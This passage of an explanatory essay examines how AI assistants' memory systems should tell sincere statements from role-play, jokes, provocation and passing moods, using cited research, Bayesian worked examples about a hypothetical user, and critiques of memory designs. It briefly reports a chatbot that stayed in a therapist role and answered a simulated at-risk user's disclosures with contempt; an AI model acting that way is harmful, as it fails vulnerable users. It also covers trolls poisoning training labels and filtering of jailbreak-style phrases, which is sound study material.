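Colm's smuggler scene is very weak evidence that he breaks the law, because crime is such a common subject for fiction. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular chatbots on Character.AI, a site where people create characters and chat with them. About 8% of the descriptions involved the mafia or organised crime, and 22% involved violence or abuse. Half of these chatbots had each exchanged more than 28 million messages with users. Most people who play such scenes are probably not criminals.

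The scene is better evidence of what Colm enjoys. Ma and colleagues used a language model to sort 22,374 Reddit posts about Character.AI, and creative work made up 20% of the motives users gave. One user role-played to practise writing dialogue, which didn't come naturally to them. "Writes fan fiction and finds dialogue hard" would be a useful memory entry, even though no character in the story would say it.

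Another user wrote that she is a lesbian who sometimes plays romances with male characters, "because I'm not my character and it's fun". An assistant that took those scenes literally would get her orientation wrong, and every new romance would seem to confirm the mistake. A memory that she "enjoys romance role-play" would be accurate, though she may not want an assistant to remember that either.

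A test can also contain a real preference. When Colm writes "I'm a physicist, so skip the basics", the first half is false, but he may well want to skip the basics. The assistant could follow that preference for the rest of the conversation without storing physicist as his profession.

### Why not discard all fiction?

People sometimes put personal things into invented scenes, according to their own accounts. Storing nothing about the user from fiction is the simplest way to prevent entries like "is divorced", but it would also leave these things out. Emotional regulation, which includes seeking support and expressing deep feelings, made up 29% of the motives in the posts that Ma and colleagues sorted. One of these users was in therapy and also used Character.AI to work through trauma. Kieserman and colleagues quote someone who role-plays situations that had previously triggered mental health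 episodes, because in a scene nobody can get hurt.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found similar uses in 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Users described exploring who they were and rehearsing relationships. They could still feel guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. In a much more serious case, *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) cites a court complaint about a user in real crisis who sometimes presented requests as fiction writing.

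These accounts show that fiction can express real pain, but because people chose to post them, they don't show how often it does. They also don't justify taking scenes literally, since someone who acts out an argument with a father may be thinking of their own father or of a film. Readers can understand the user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues because the user gave an explanation outside the scene. If a user gives the assistant a similar explanation, that is a sincere statement, and the assistant can remember it if the user wants.

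A better rule would therefore be to take no facts about the user's life from lines spoken in character, but to listen to what the user says about the scene when out of character. The assistant should still respond to signs of distress during the scene, because deciding what to say is separate from deciding what to store. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a chatbot that failed to respond appropriately while playing a therapist. A simulated user confided in it, and although the risk was stated explicitly at another point in the conversation, the chatbot stayed in character and answered the man's disclosures with contempt.

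Jokes raise the same problem. Suppose Colm types "Another weekend with no plans, my social life is thriving". DyadMem's rule would keep "has a thriving social life" out of memory and could preserve the real meaning as an episode. But the instructions also require annotators to skip purely emotional reactions that add no new information, so a vaguer joke about loneliness might leave no trace. That is reasonable for one joke, but if Colm made a similar joke every Friday, the repetition would be worth noticing, and a system that had kept none of the jokes could not detect it.

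Some distress comes without a joke or any change of tone. The test script in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) has simulated users start with flat, everyday messages and let small hints slip through, such as loneliness presented as boredom. The script reflects the researchers' assumption about how people behave, which is plausible but not measured. None of the five cues would pick up such a message, because it looks sincere and ordinary.

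### Learning from users while ignoring trolls

Researchers had to deal with provocation before assistants had personal memories. In 2022 Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 online to the public. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how a system could learn from such users without learning from the trolls among them. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the human messages in a set of BlenderBot 3 conversations to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all the human messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

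The researchers built a benchmark called SafetyMix for their main experiment. Its users send messages and label each one safe or unsafe. Half the users are helpers who label correctly, and half are trolls. Ordinary trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight trolls" send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and label all of them safe. Each method in the table removes suspicious data, meaning labels that disagree with a model trained on other parts of the data, and then trains a classifier on the rest.

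| What the system removes | Error rate with ordinary trolls | Error rate with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| All messages from suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the bad data, identified in advance | 8% | 5% |

When all users were helpers, the error rate was 4%. Removing users entirely was too severe, because even trolls labelled some messages correctly. The best practical method against ordinary trolls removed the worst users and then checked the remaining users' messages one by one. No method did better than ordinary training when the users included gaslight trolls, who provided no correctly labelled examples of the difficult messages.

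The researchers also tried a softer method that gives each message *x* a trust score:

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g(other messages from the same user)

Here *f* measures how trustworthy the message looks by itself, *g* is the average of that measure over the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between the two. This method reduced the error rate with ordinary trolls to 15%. In the real BlenderBot 3 conversations, it also identified bad messages more accurately than judging each one separately.

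Ju and colleagues were training one system from many people, so if they discarded everything a troll had written, the helpers could still teach the system what it needed. An assistant's personal memory of Colm depends almost entirely on what Colm says, so ignoring him would leave it with almost no memory of him. Other users' messages can help show that an insult is unsafe, but they can't show whether Colm is a physicist. If he makes the same false claim in every conversation, he resembles a gaslight troll, since he never supplies the true statement that would expose the claim.

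Judging a message partly by its author's record is still useful, but the record should cover similar messages, not everything the person has said. If Colm often makes outrageous political remarks late on Fridays, the system has a reason to doubt the next one, but not to doubt him when he mentions his peanut allergy.

Recognising a provocation also does not show what the user believes. Hong and colleagues found that models often correctly identified a comment as playful but misjudged its target or how serious it was. One comment mocked the news that a person with Down syndrome had become a lawyer, and a model interpreted it as praise. Another joked lightly about a religious visa for wealthy people, and a model interpreted it as a much stronger moral criticism. With Colm's remark about history exams, the first kind of mistake might produce the memory "wants better history teaching" and the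 second "opposes universal suffrage". His view could be either of these or something in between, and an assistant loses little by storing nothing about it.

### When to ask

Sometimes the text does not contain enough information to tell what a comment means. The hardest questions in the benchmark by Hong and colleagues were the 343 that annotators had revised. People answered only 64% of them correctly. Agreement between readers, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was about 0.53, compared with 0.85 on the random sample. The researchers warn that some of the reference answers may be disputable. If people who have read the whole exchange disagree about what a comment means, a stronger model may not be able to tell either.

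Unlike those readers, an assistant can ask the person who wrote the message. The DyadMem instructions support this, since under them an assistant's guess about a user counts as the user's own statement only if the user clearly confirms it.

Clarifying questions have drawbacks, especially during role-play, where they can interrupt the story. Ma and colleagues quote a user who corrects the chatbot in the middle of a story and then deletes the correction to keep the story immersive. A question about whether Colm is really divorced should wait until the scene is over. If Colm is being provocative, asking "Do you really mean that?" may give him the reaction he wanted.

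Asking the user makes most sense when the possible readings would lead to different entries, the entry would affect later answers, and the rest of the conversation is unlikely to show which reading is right. Colm's "I'm a physicist" meets all three conditions. The assistant could ask, "Should I remember that for next time, or is it just for this explanation?" Colm can then choose the second option without admitting that he was testing. If a user mentions an allergy, the assistant should ask even if it suspects a joke, because a wrong guess could be dangerous. If a joke might be hiding distress, the assistant should immediately ask how the user is doing rather than what to store.

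The design of a memory system limits when it can check a doubtful entry with the user. Claude takes notes during the conversation, so it could check with Colm while he is still there. ChatGPT's background process reads conversations afterwards, so it would have to hold the entry back until Colm returned, and by then he might have forgotten claiming to be a physicist.

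## Telling a passing mood from a lasting trait

Colm meant what he typed at 1 a.m., so a check for jokes or role-play would not have kept "wants to leave engineering" out of memory. Even when a message is sincere, it is hard to know how long it will stay true. Psychologists face the same problem with personality questionnaires, because being tired, cheerful or annoyed that day can affect a person's answers.

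### Trait, state and error

*Latent state-trait theory* deals with this by splitting every observation into parts. Rolf Steyer and colleagues set out its current form in *A theory of states and traits--revised* (2015), starting from the fact that observations are fallible and never happen "in a situational vacuum". Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, write the split as

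Y = ξ + ζ + ε

Suppose Y is a score for how unhappy Colm sounds about his job in one message. The trait, ξ, is how unhappy he usually is. The state part, ζ, is how far that night moved him from that level. The error, ε, is everything that affects the score other than how Colm feels, such as a clumsy phrase or a misreading by the scoring model.

A single score can't show how much of it reflects a passing state and how much is measurement error. Researchers separate the two by taking several measurements at once. Nacke and Mayer use data from 114 working adults who reported up to twice a day for two weeks how "glorious", "brilliant" or "powerful" they felt. If all of a person's ratings rise together one afternoon, that person probably did feel grander than usual, but if only "glorious" rises, error is more likely.

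With scores from many people on many occasions, researchers can calculate the trait's share of the total variance (a measure of how widely scores spread). This share is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

ICC = Var(ξ) / [Var(ξ) + Var(ζ) + Var(ε)]

If the ICC were 1, people would differ from each other but each would stay the same from day to day, so a single message would be enough to judge a person's trait. An ICC of 0 would mean that people had no lasting differences. The rest of the variance, 1 − ICC, includes both state and error, but it is easy to mistake all of it for state.

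### How much people vary from day to day

The psychologist William Fleeson measured how much people's behaviour varies by repeatedly asking them how they had behaved in the previous half hour. According to *How Stable, Really?*, which summarises his studies with Patrick Gallagher, behaviour varied more within one person than between people, and "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". Still, people who scored higher on a trait questionnaire showed more of that trait in their behaviour on average. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of states, so an introvert has talkative evenings, but fewer of them than an extravert.

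Much of this research uses the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood) and openness. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites ICCs of 0.18 to 0.33 for momentary versions of these traits. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* reports ICCs from 0.16 for extraversion to 0.26 for neuroticism and agreeableness, based on more than 900 people followed for six days.

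Other measures are much more stable. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports ICCs of 0.54 to 0.67 for what older people experienced and 0.31 to 0.55 for what they did. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), most ICCs for people's ratings of AI-written messages were between 0.54 and 0.82, but the ICC for perceived empathy was only 0.23. One message about how Colm likes an assistant to write may therefore be better evidence of his lasting preferences than one message about how he feels.

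### The Chameleon study

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, looked for the same variation in what people type. Their dataset, Chameleon, contains 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users. Each user contributed three posts, each from a different subreddit (a community within Reddit).

The researchers used a program called SEANCE to count words in each post using dictionaries of emotional and social language, and GPT-4o to pick out passages that suggested how the author thinks and feels. GPT-4o then answered standard questionnaires as if it were the author, once from each set of features; none of these users filled in a questionnaire themselves. Each post received two scores on each of 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, which the researchers put on a common scale and averaged.

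The mean intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.26 for the scores based on word counts, 0.28 for GPT-4o's scores and 0.27 for the average of both. Harry and colleagues concluded that 72% to 74% of the psychological variation in text reflects the user's state.

There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion, starting with how weakly the two sets of scores agree. Each post was measured twice, which is what researchers need to separate state from error, but the two sets of scores on the same dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues blame calibration, meaning that the two methods use the scales differently. Differences of scale don't affect a correlation, though, which is why temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit correlate perfectly. If both methods measured the same thing equally well and made unrelated errors, a correlation of 0.06 would mean that trait and state together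 made up about 6% of the variance and error the rest. If one method is instead much better than the other, the worse one measures almost nothing.

Harry and colleagues report that each post's two profiles correlated at 0.71 across all 26 dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because profiles of two different people would also look alike. Most people score higher for caring about others than for gambling, and the formula uses the scores from before the researchers put them on a common scale.

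The ICC itself is close to what random numbers would produce. Suppose every score were pure noise. The average of a user's three scores would still differ from other users' averages by luck, with a third of the variance of single scores. Counting those differences as trait gives

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

The study's limitations section acknowledges that its estimates include this kind of error and calls 26% an upper bound. The standard formula removes the error. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a separate study of simulated personalities, gives it as

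ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / [MS_between + (k − 1) × MS_within]

Here k is the number of scores per person, MS_within is the variance within people, and MS_between is k times the variance of people's averages. For pure noise, the two MS values are equal on average, so the ICC is about zero. Harry and Feng, two of the researchers behind Chameleon, applied a correction of this kind to the Big Five scores in *Personas Are Not People* (2026) and got a mean ICC of 0.013 instead of 0.27.

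The study's most striking statistic has the same weakness. Harry and colleagues sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7% of users had posts in at least two. If the types were equally common and each post were assigned to one at random, the figure would be 97%.

The scores contain some information about state. As the researchers had predicted, both methods scored posts in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts higher on neuroticism and lower on competence than posts in a general forum, and scored posts about personal finance higher on security and achievement. But these differences are averages over many posts, and a memory system that reads one message by Colm has to interpret a single score. Chameleon mainly shows how little one post reveals about its author's personality, at least when software reads it.

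### Did AI models notice the user's state?

Harry and colleagues also gave six psychological profiles to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, all old models by late 2026. The profiles included an anxious person who seeks reassurance and a confident, ambitious one. Each model answered 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas, once with each profile and once without any. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same question ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, where 1 means identical, and the researchers called the models "state-blind".

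The models were told to answer *as* the person in the profile, so this is less relevant to assistants than it sounds. The experiment does not show whether an assistant would reassure an anxious user. Harry and colleagues also stress that every profile moved the answers about equally far, 19% to 22%, from the answer given without a profile, but answers can move equally far in different directions. When asked about peace through military strength, Llama wrote "Am I overthinking this?" as the anxious person and laughed at the idea as a sceptical one.

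The last experiment concerned *reward models*, which score answers during training so that an assistant learns to write the kind that scores well. Three reward models scored the same answers with and without a profile of the user:

| Reward model | Change in score with the anxious profile | Change in score with the ambitious profile |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 |
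| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 |

The score changes are in standard deviations. Harry and colleagues warn that developers could unintentionally train an assistant to favour or neglect vulnerable users through their choice of reward model. The reward models do disagree, but DeBERTa and Skywork lowered the score by about as much for the ambitious user, so the presence of a profile seems to affect their scores more than distress does. A lower score may also be correct, because GPT-4o wrote the answers without seeing any profile, and an answer that ignores a user's panic is worse for that user.

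### How many occasions are enough?

Averaging over several occasions brings out the trait, because good and bad nights partly cancel out. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of such an average, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the trait. For n occasions it is

R = n × ICC / [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

An ICC of 0.27 is a reasonable value for Big Five behaviour in daily life, regardless of the problems with Chameleon. At that value, one message has a reliability of 0.27, and three messages together have a reliability of 0.81 / 1.54 = 0.53. The table also includes a typical ICC for people's ratings of AI messages and the corrected ICC for Chameleon.

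| What the scores measure | 1 occasion | 3 occasions | 10 occasions | 11 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five behaviour in daily life | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Ratings of AI messages | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Big Five scores from Reddit posts | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Reaching 0.80 with the Reddit scores would take about 300 posts per user.

These figures hold only if the messages come from different occasions. If Colm sends ten angry messages in one night, they all share that night's state, and averaging them removes only the error. With T, S and E as the shares of trait, state and error, d as the number of occasions and m as the number of messages on each, the reliability is

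R = T / [T + S/d + E/(d × m)]

Suppose T is 0.27, S is 0.45 and E is 0.28 (the split between S and E is invented for this example). Ten messages, each from a different night, have a reliability of 0.79, but ten from the same night have only 0.36. Even a thousand messages from that night would not raise it above 0.38. A system that counts messages instead of occasions would badly overestimate the reliability of its evidence about Colm.

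Recording someone's mood on more occasions doesn't help if those occasions are unrepresentative. In daily-life studies the researchers decide when to ask, whereas Colm decides when to write to his assistant, and he may do so mostly when something has broken. If so, the average of his messages would reliably measure how he feels on bad days rather than how he usually feels.

### Responding to a mood and storing it

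A message can be good evidence of how a user feels tonight but poor evidence of how they will feel next month. In the example above, trait and state together account for 72% of the variance in one message's score, while the trait alone accounts for only 27%. After ten messages in one night, the combined share rises to 96%, but the trait's share rises only to 36%. A mood should therefore strongly affect the assistant's current reply but only weakly affect its lasting profile of the user.

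If Colm asks for help with the incident report at 1 a.m., the assistant could acknowledge his awful evening, keep the report short and leave career planning for another day. When he asks about databases the following week, it should not assume he is leaving engineering. Dash and colleagues found that about a tenth of the ChatGPT memory entries they audited recorded emotions or perceptions, so there is a practical risk of a passing mood affecting later conversations in this way.

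An experiment by Harry and Feng suggests that a model given a fixed description of a person can apply it too uniformly. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the Reddit users from Chameleon in different subreddits, with each user's profile held fixed. Differences between users made up 91% of the variation in its answers, compared with about 1% in the real posts. When they also named the subreddit, the share fell only to 80%. An assistant talks to its user instead of imitating them, but it receives memory entries in much the same form and could apply "is unhappy at work" just as uniformly.

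An assistant should also limit how strongly it responds to a mood it has only inferred. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, assess the same call-centre conversations repeatedly. Only 31 of 213 measures of the caller's state met the researchers' criteria for reliability. Because the conversations stayed the same, changes in a score could not reflect changes in the caller. The researchers conclude that unstable measures should not be used to steer a live conversation, though some remain useful as averages in later analysis. Colm's words, "I'm done with engineering", are a safer basis for a sympathetic reply than a hidden frustration score, and a single score of that kind should not be stored in his profile.

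### When low moods keep coming back

Recurring moods reveal something about a person, so a system that discarded them all would lose information. According to *Longitudinal relation between state-trait maternal irritability and harsh parenting*, the trait accounted for roughly 32% to 45% of the variance in answers to questions about mothers' irritability. In *The stable component of maternal depressive symptoms*, a nine-year study, the part of mothers' symptoms that persisted across three measurements predicted emotional and behavioural symptoms in their children. *The brain represents people as the mental states they habitually experience* cites the view that repeated reports of momentary states can measure a trait better than one questionnaire about the trait. On that view, Colm's reports of his mood over a year of evenings could be more informative than his description of himself.

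An assistant can't decide what to remember just by counting low moods. Suppose Colm writes a despairing message on each of eleven nights. If they all fall within one disastrous project, they resemble one long episode, and the assistant could accurately record that he "has been worn down by the migration project since early March". The date matters because the entry should carry less weight once the project ends.

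If the eleven nights are spread over a year and each follows an outage, the lasting fact is how he reacts to outages. His average mood might be ordinary, so a system that only averaged his moods would miss this. A note such as "Often talks of quitting after an outage, then carries on" would help the assistant respond well next time and make another 1 a.m. message less alarming.

A general entry such as "has often felt low this year" needs more evidence. The low messages should span months and different subjects, and the assistant should have seen enough ordinary conversations to know that Colm doesn't write only when feeling low. This requires dated records of good evenings as well as bad ones. Some research systems store states separately from traits, which makes such a comparison possible.

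Waiting for a pattern has a drawback when someone's life really has changed, because the average then includes evidence from before the change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to rate their preferences before a planned event, such as a new experience, and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of events, two to five of the six preferences a participant had linked to the event moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these shifts may have been moods, since two weeks is a short time. But in a related test with simulated users, all 25 models tested chose outdated preferences more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread.

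The reason for a change can help an assistant judge whether it will last. An outage is over by morning, while a new job or baby is likely to change what someone wants for a long time. If Colm writes "I'm done with engineering" and mentions that he has handed in his notice, the assistant should not wait for ten more messages before treating the change as lasting.

Without such an event, the assistant can wait until a pattern appears and then ask Colm about it, preferably on a calm day. A record of someone's low moods is close to health information, and many people would not want an assistant to keep one without their knowledge. Colm may also know something his messages don't show, such as that he only opens the assistant at night when he is on call.

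## How much one message should change the stored picture

An assistant can't ask Colm about everything he types, so it often has to decide for itself how much a message should change its picture of him. *STALE* (2026), which deals with outdated memories, describes this as tracking a hidden state. The assistant never observes Colm's job, marriage or health directly, and each message is only partial evidence about them. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence, covers this case if it also accounts for the chance that the user doesn't mean the message.

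### Weighing a claim by its chance of being sincere

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the message is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a user about whom the assistant knows nothing types "I'm a physicist, so skip the basics". Four quantities matter:

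- *s* is the chance that a message in this setting is sincere, which the system estimates from cues such as the opening lines of a scene.
- *a* is the chance that a sincere user writes the message if the claim is true.
- *b* is the chance that a sincere user writes it if the claim is false, perhaps because someone with a physics degree uses the word loosely.
- *q* is the chance that an insincere user writes it, whether or not it is true.

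The ratio is then

(s·a + (1 − s)·q) / (s·b + (1 − s)·q)

Let a be 0.5, b 0.005 and q 0.05, and suppose that 2% of people who ask such questions are physicists. (These numbers, like the others in the worked examples about Colm, are invented.)

| Chance that the message is sincere (s) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the user is a physicist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 17% |
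| 0.1 | 2 | 4% |

Lowering s from 1 to 0.9 adds only a little doubt but halves the ratio. Sincere people hardly ever make this claim falsely, so even a few insincere users account for about half of the false claims.

The value of s has to come from the setting, before the system considers the claim itself. With s at 0.9, the chance that this message is sincere is only 73%, because physicists are rare and a sincere message is therefore less likely than an insincere one to claim to come from a physicist. If a developer asked a model to rate the sincerity of the finished message and used that rating as s, the calculation would count the rarity of physicists twice.

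The starting estimate also depends on what the assistant has already stored. Its memory lists Colm as a software engineer, so the chance that he is a physicist might start at 0.1% instead of 2%. With s at 0.9, the message raises that chance only to about 5%. But if the stored entry were false, the assistant would be just as slow to believe a true correction.

A passing mood affects a different part of the formula. Colm is sincere when he types "I'm done with engineering", so s is close to 1, but many engineers who will happily stay in the job might write the same thing after a night like his. If 30% of engineers with a lasting wish to leave would write it, and 10% of those without one, the ratio is 3. The message then raises the chance that Colm has a lasting wish to leave from 5% to 14%.

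The formula also assumes that insincere users write the line equally often whether or not it is true. Sarcasm breaks that assumption. Someone with no plans is more likely to write "my social life is thriving" sarcastically, so the message can make its literal claim less likely. Provocation may make the claim more likely. If people who half believe a remark are twice as likely to provoke others with it, the remark has a ratio of 2 even when nobody means it literally.

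### Ten lines from one scene

Suppose Colm mentions the divorce ten times while playing the smuggler, and the system has seen the start of the scene and puts s at 0.1. Each line has a ratio of about 2.09. If the system treated the lines as independent, it would multiply the ten ratios together and get nearly 1,600, which would raise the claim's probability from 2% to 97%.

The mistake is that all ten lines have one cause. Once Colm has decided to play a divorced smuggler, he will keep mentioning the divorce about as readily as a divorced man would. The nine later lines are roughly as likely under either explanation, so they barely move the ratio. At most they rule out a slip by a sincere user, which removes s·b from the bottom of the formula:

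(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05) = 2.11

The chance that Colm is divorced stays at about 4%, the same as after one line of the role-play. Ten complaints from one bad night have a similar problem, since they all reflect the same state. If Colm asked about tax after a divorce the following week, outside any role-play, that would be new evidence because the role-play would not explain it.

### How sure the system needs to be

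A 17% chance is far too low for some entries and more than enough for others. Let p be the chance that an entry is true, B the benefit of storing it if it is true, and C the cost of storing it if it is false, both compared with storing nothing. Storing has an expected gain of

p·B − (1 − p)·C

which is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

If remembering a real peanut allergy has a benefit of 50 and avoiding peanuts needlessly has a harm of 1, the probability threshold for storing the allergy is 1/51, or about 2%. For a political label, the benefit might be 1 and the harm of a false one 20, since it could slant later answers and embarrass the user if someone else saw it. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 95%.

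A sensible system would apply a 2% threshold for recording a peanut allergy only when a message has raised the chance that the user has one. Otherwise, the threshold might justify recording the allergy for everyone, because about 2% of people may have it. The system would also word a doubtful entry as "may be allergic to peanuts".

The benefit also depends on whether the assistant uses what it has stored. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested whether 16 memory systems could recall a fact about a user and whether they acted on it when it mattered. Mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, acted on 54.6% of the facts it recalled. At that rate, the benefit of storing the allergy falls from 50 to about 27 and the threshold rises to 3.5%, which is still very low.

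The assistant can use the same numbers to decide whether to ask the user a question. Without asking, its expected loss is p·B if it stores nothing and (1 − p)·C if it stores the entry, and it can choose the smaller. Asking is worthwhile if the interruption does less harm than that smaller loss and the user is likely to answer honestly. For the unknown user with a 49% chance of being a physicist, a benefit of 1 from a correct entry and a harm of 3 from a wrong one give an expected loss of 0.49, so a brief question may be justified. For a political view with a 17% chance of being the user's own, the loss is 0.17, and the assistant can let the remark go.

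### What confidence scores measure

Many research systems attach a confidence score to each entry, but the score often measures something other than the chance that the entry is true. In *REAL* (2026), a model scores statements by their wording. Words like "might" and "perhaps" lower the score, "is" and "always" raise it, and only statements above a threshold count as core evidence for later answers. This would favour "I'm a physicist", said as a joke or a test, over a sincere "I think I might be allergic to peanuts", since people seldom hedge when joking or testing and careful people often hedge about real symptoms.

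*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) uses more of the available evidence. It scores each fact on whether the user stated it directly, how precise it is and whether it agrees with existing memory. If the score is below 0.6, the system holds the fact back and asks the user about it at the next suitable moment. The conflict with "software engineer" could trigger a useful question about the physics. But the threshold is the same for every subject, so an allergy with a score of 0.5 would also stay out of memory until the assistant asked about it.

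ConsistencyGate, the filter that scores how strongly the source text supports an entry, has a similar limitation. Zhang and Li offer a version whose threshold rises as memory fills up, but the threshold is no lower for an allergy than for a political label. They also stress that "consistency is a proxy for correctness". The filter checks that the system has understood the words correctly but leaves out s from the Bayesian formula.

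A filter could still help with Colm's claim to be a physicist if it compared the claim with his stored job. One of Zhang and Li's tests did something close to this with 41 personal facts, such as someone's occupation. The researchers stored the true version of each fact in memory, then gave the filter that version and another with one detail wrong. Their percentages imply that the filter accepted 38 of the true versions and 22 of the wrong ones. So storing "software engineer" would not reliably keep "is a physicist" out of memory. A stricter filter would be more likely to reject a true update when someone really changed jobs.

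### MemBubble's extraction scheme

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, needed lasting preferences from real conversations to build a benchmark. Their instructions tell a model to write each preference or fact as one sentence and fill in several fields, including:

- the exact words that support it, copied from a user message
- whether the user stated it or the model inferred it
- a confidence of 0.1, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 or 0.95
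- a time scope, which can be long-term, short-term, recent, past or unknown

Keeping confidence separate from time scope helps with Colm's 1 a.m. message. The system can be 95% sure that he was fed up and still mark the feeling as short-term. With a single score, it would have to choose between doubting a sincere statement and treating it as permanent. The instructions go further and exclude momentary emotions and one-off requests.

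A model from a different family then checks whether each candidate preference belongs to the user, and not to the assistant, another person or a character the user is playing. It also checks whether the entry claims too much. If someone once asks for code in ANSI C, an old standard of the C language, "prefers C examples in ANSI C" fails this check. On a sample of 200 candidates, the model's verdicts agreed with one human annotator's 86% of the time and with another's 90.5% of the time.

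That is encouraging for over-general entries, but it is weaker evidence about role-play, because Tan and colleagues had already removed conversations that looked like role-play or attempts to get around a model's safety rules. They searched for phrases such as "pretend to be" and "stay in character", and for text between pairs of asterisks. Discarding whole conversations is fine for a benchmark with plenty to choose from, but an assistant that did the same would lose anything serious Colm said during the scene. The search would also match an ordinary request to act as a proofreader, because "act as a" was one of the phrases.

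Colm's physicist claim would pass the second check, since he made it about himself and with no sign of a game.

### States and traits in PGMem

A more elaborate approach keeps the evidence and the conclusions in one connected store. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PGMem*, use four kinds of record, which would apply to Colm's bad night like this:

1. **Context** holds the original exchange.
2. **State** holds something true for now, such as "The user is fed up with engineering".
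3. **Episode** summarises a stretch of conversation: he spent the evening fixing an outage and asked for help with a report.
4. **Trait** holds a lasting pattern. The system looks for one only after several stretches of conversation, and adds it only if it would still be true of the user "in general".

The system also links records that support or contradict each other, or where a newer one replaces an older one. When the user asks a question, it ranks the relevant records partly by a validity score. If S is the number of records that support an entry and C is now the number that count against it, the score is

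(S + α) / (S + C + 2α)

where α is a small constant. With α set to 1, an entry with no evidence either way scores 0.5, and one with three supporting records and none against scores 0.8. One wrong link therefore changes the score only a little.

The score is weak because it counts records rather than independent occasions. Ten supporting records from the smuggler scene would give "is divorced" a score of 0.92. The "in general" test works well against the 1 a.m. message but gives almost no protection against fiction. It would let the divorce through, because a divorce is the kind of fact that holds in general.

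Choi and colleagues checked 25 links of each kind by hand. They found that 80% of the support links were correct, but only 52% of the replacement links and 36% of the contradiction links were. One incorrect link treated feeling proud after reaching the top of a ladder as a replacement for feeling "overwhelmed today", though these were two unrelated passing moods. The average history also had more than a hundred supporting links for every contradiction, so the evidence that should lower a score was scarce and unreliable.

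A very small model with 1.7 billion parameters made these links, and a larger one would probably do better. Even so, storing states and traits raised accuracy from 39% to 46% on a multiple-choice test about users with long histories. The benchmarks used synthetic conversations. They show that the records help an assistant follow changing preferences, but they don't show that it can ignore pretended ones.

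PGMem also has something like the cost-based threshold. It gives a state high priority if ignoring it would make an answer clearly wrong or unsafe, and can then bring it up even when the question seems unrelated. A peanut allergy should qualify, so it could come up when Colm asks where to take his team for lunch.

### Why recency and intensity favour moods

*PersonaVLM* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that adapts to a user over time and includes the user's main preferences in every conversation. When updating those preferences, the assistant is instructed to "Emphasize recency and intensity" and to ignore temporary or weak ones. Recency helps when tastes change, as in the paper's example of someone who switches from Sprite to Coca-Cola. Intensity is a poorer guide, because how strongly someone feels now doesn't show how long the feeling will last. Colm's 1 a.m. message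 is both recent and intense, so the instruction to ignore weak preferences would not exclude it. The model would have to recognise it as temporary.

For basic facts such as a person's occupation, the instructions let new information overwrite the old value. A single message saying "I'm a physicist" could therefore replace "software engineer". In Bayesian terms, this gives the earlier evidence no weight.

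PersonaVLM also keeps a score from 1 to 5 for each of the Big Five personality traits. After every message, a model infers the user's "momentary" personality, and the system blends the result into the lasting profile:

new profile = λ × old profile + (1 − λ) × momentary scores

The value of λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over the first 50 messages, so early messages count heavily and each one after the 50th has a weight of 10%. Ten of these later messages on one bad night would reduce the old profile's weight to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If Colm's score for neuroticism was 2 and all ten messages scored 5, his score would be almost 4 by the end of the night.

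Colm's ordinary messages might not bring the stored score back down. The system skips the update when all five momentary scores are a neutral 3, which Nie and colleagues say is typical of impersonal exchanges, and his questions about databases would probably score that way. A profile meant to be stable could then still reflect one night after weeks of normal use, because contented people reveal little about their personality when they ask technical questions.

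The evidence that this profile improves answers is also weak. On a test in which a model picks the better-suited of two answers, accuracy was 49.6% with the profile and 45.6% without it, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

An update rule can resist isolated remarks better if it keeps track of how much evidence it already has. *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) uses a weighted average:

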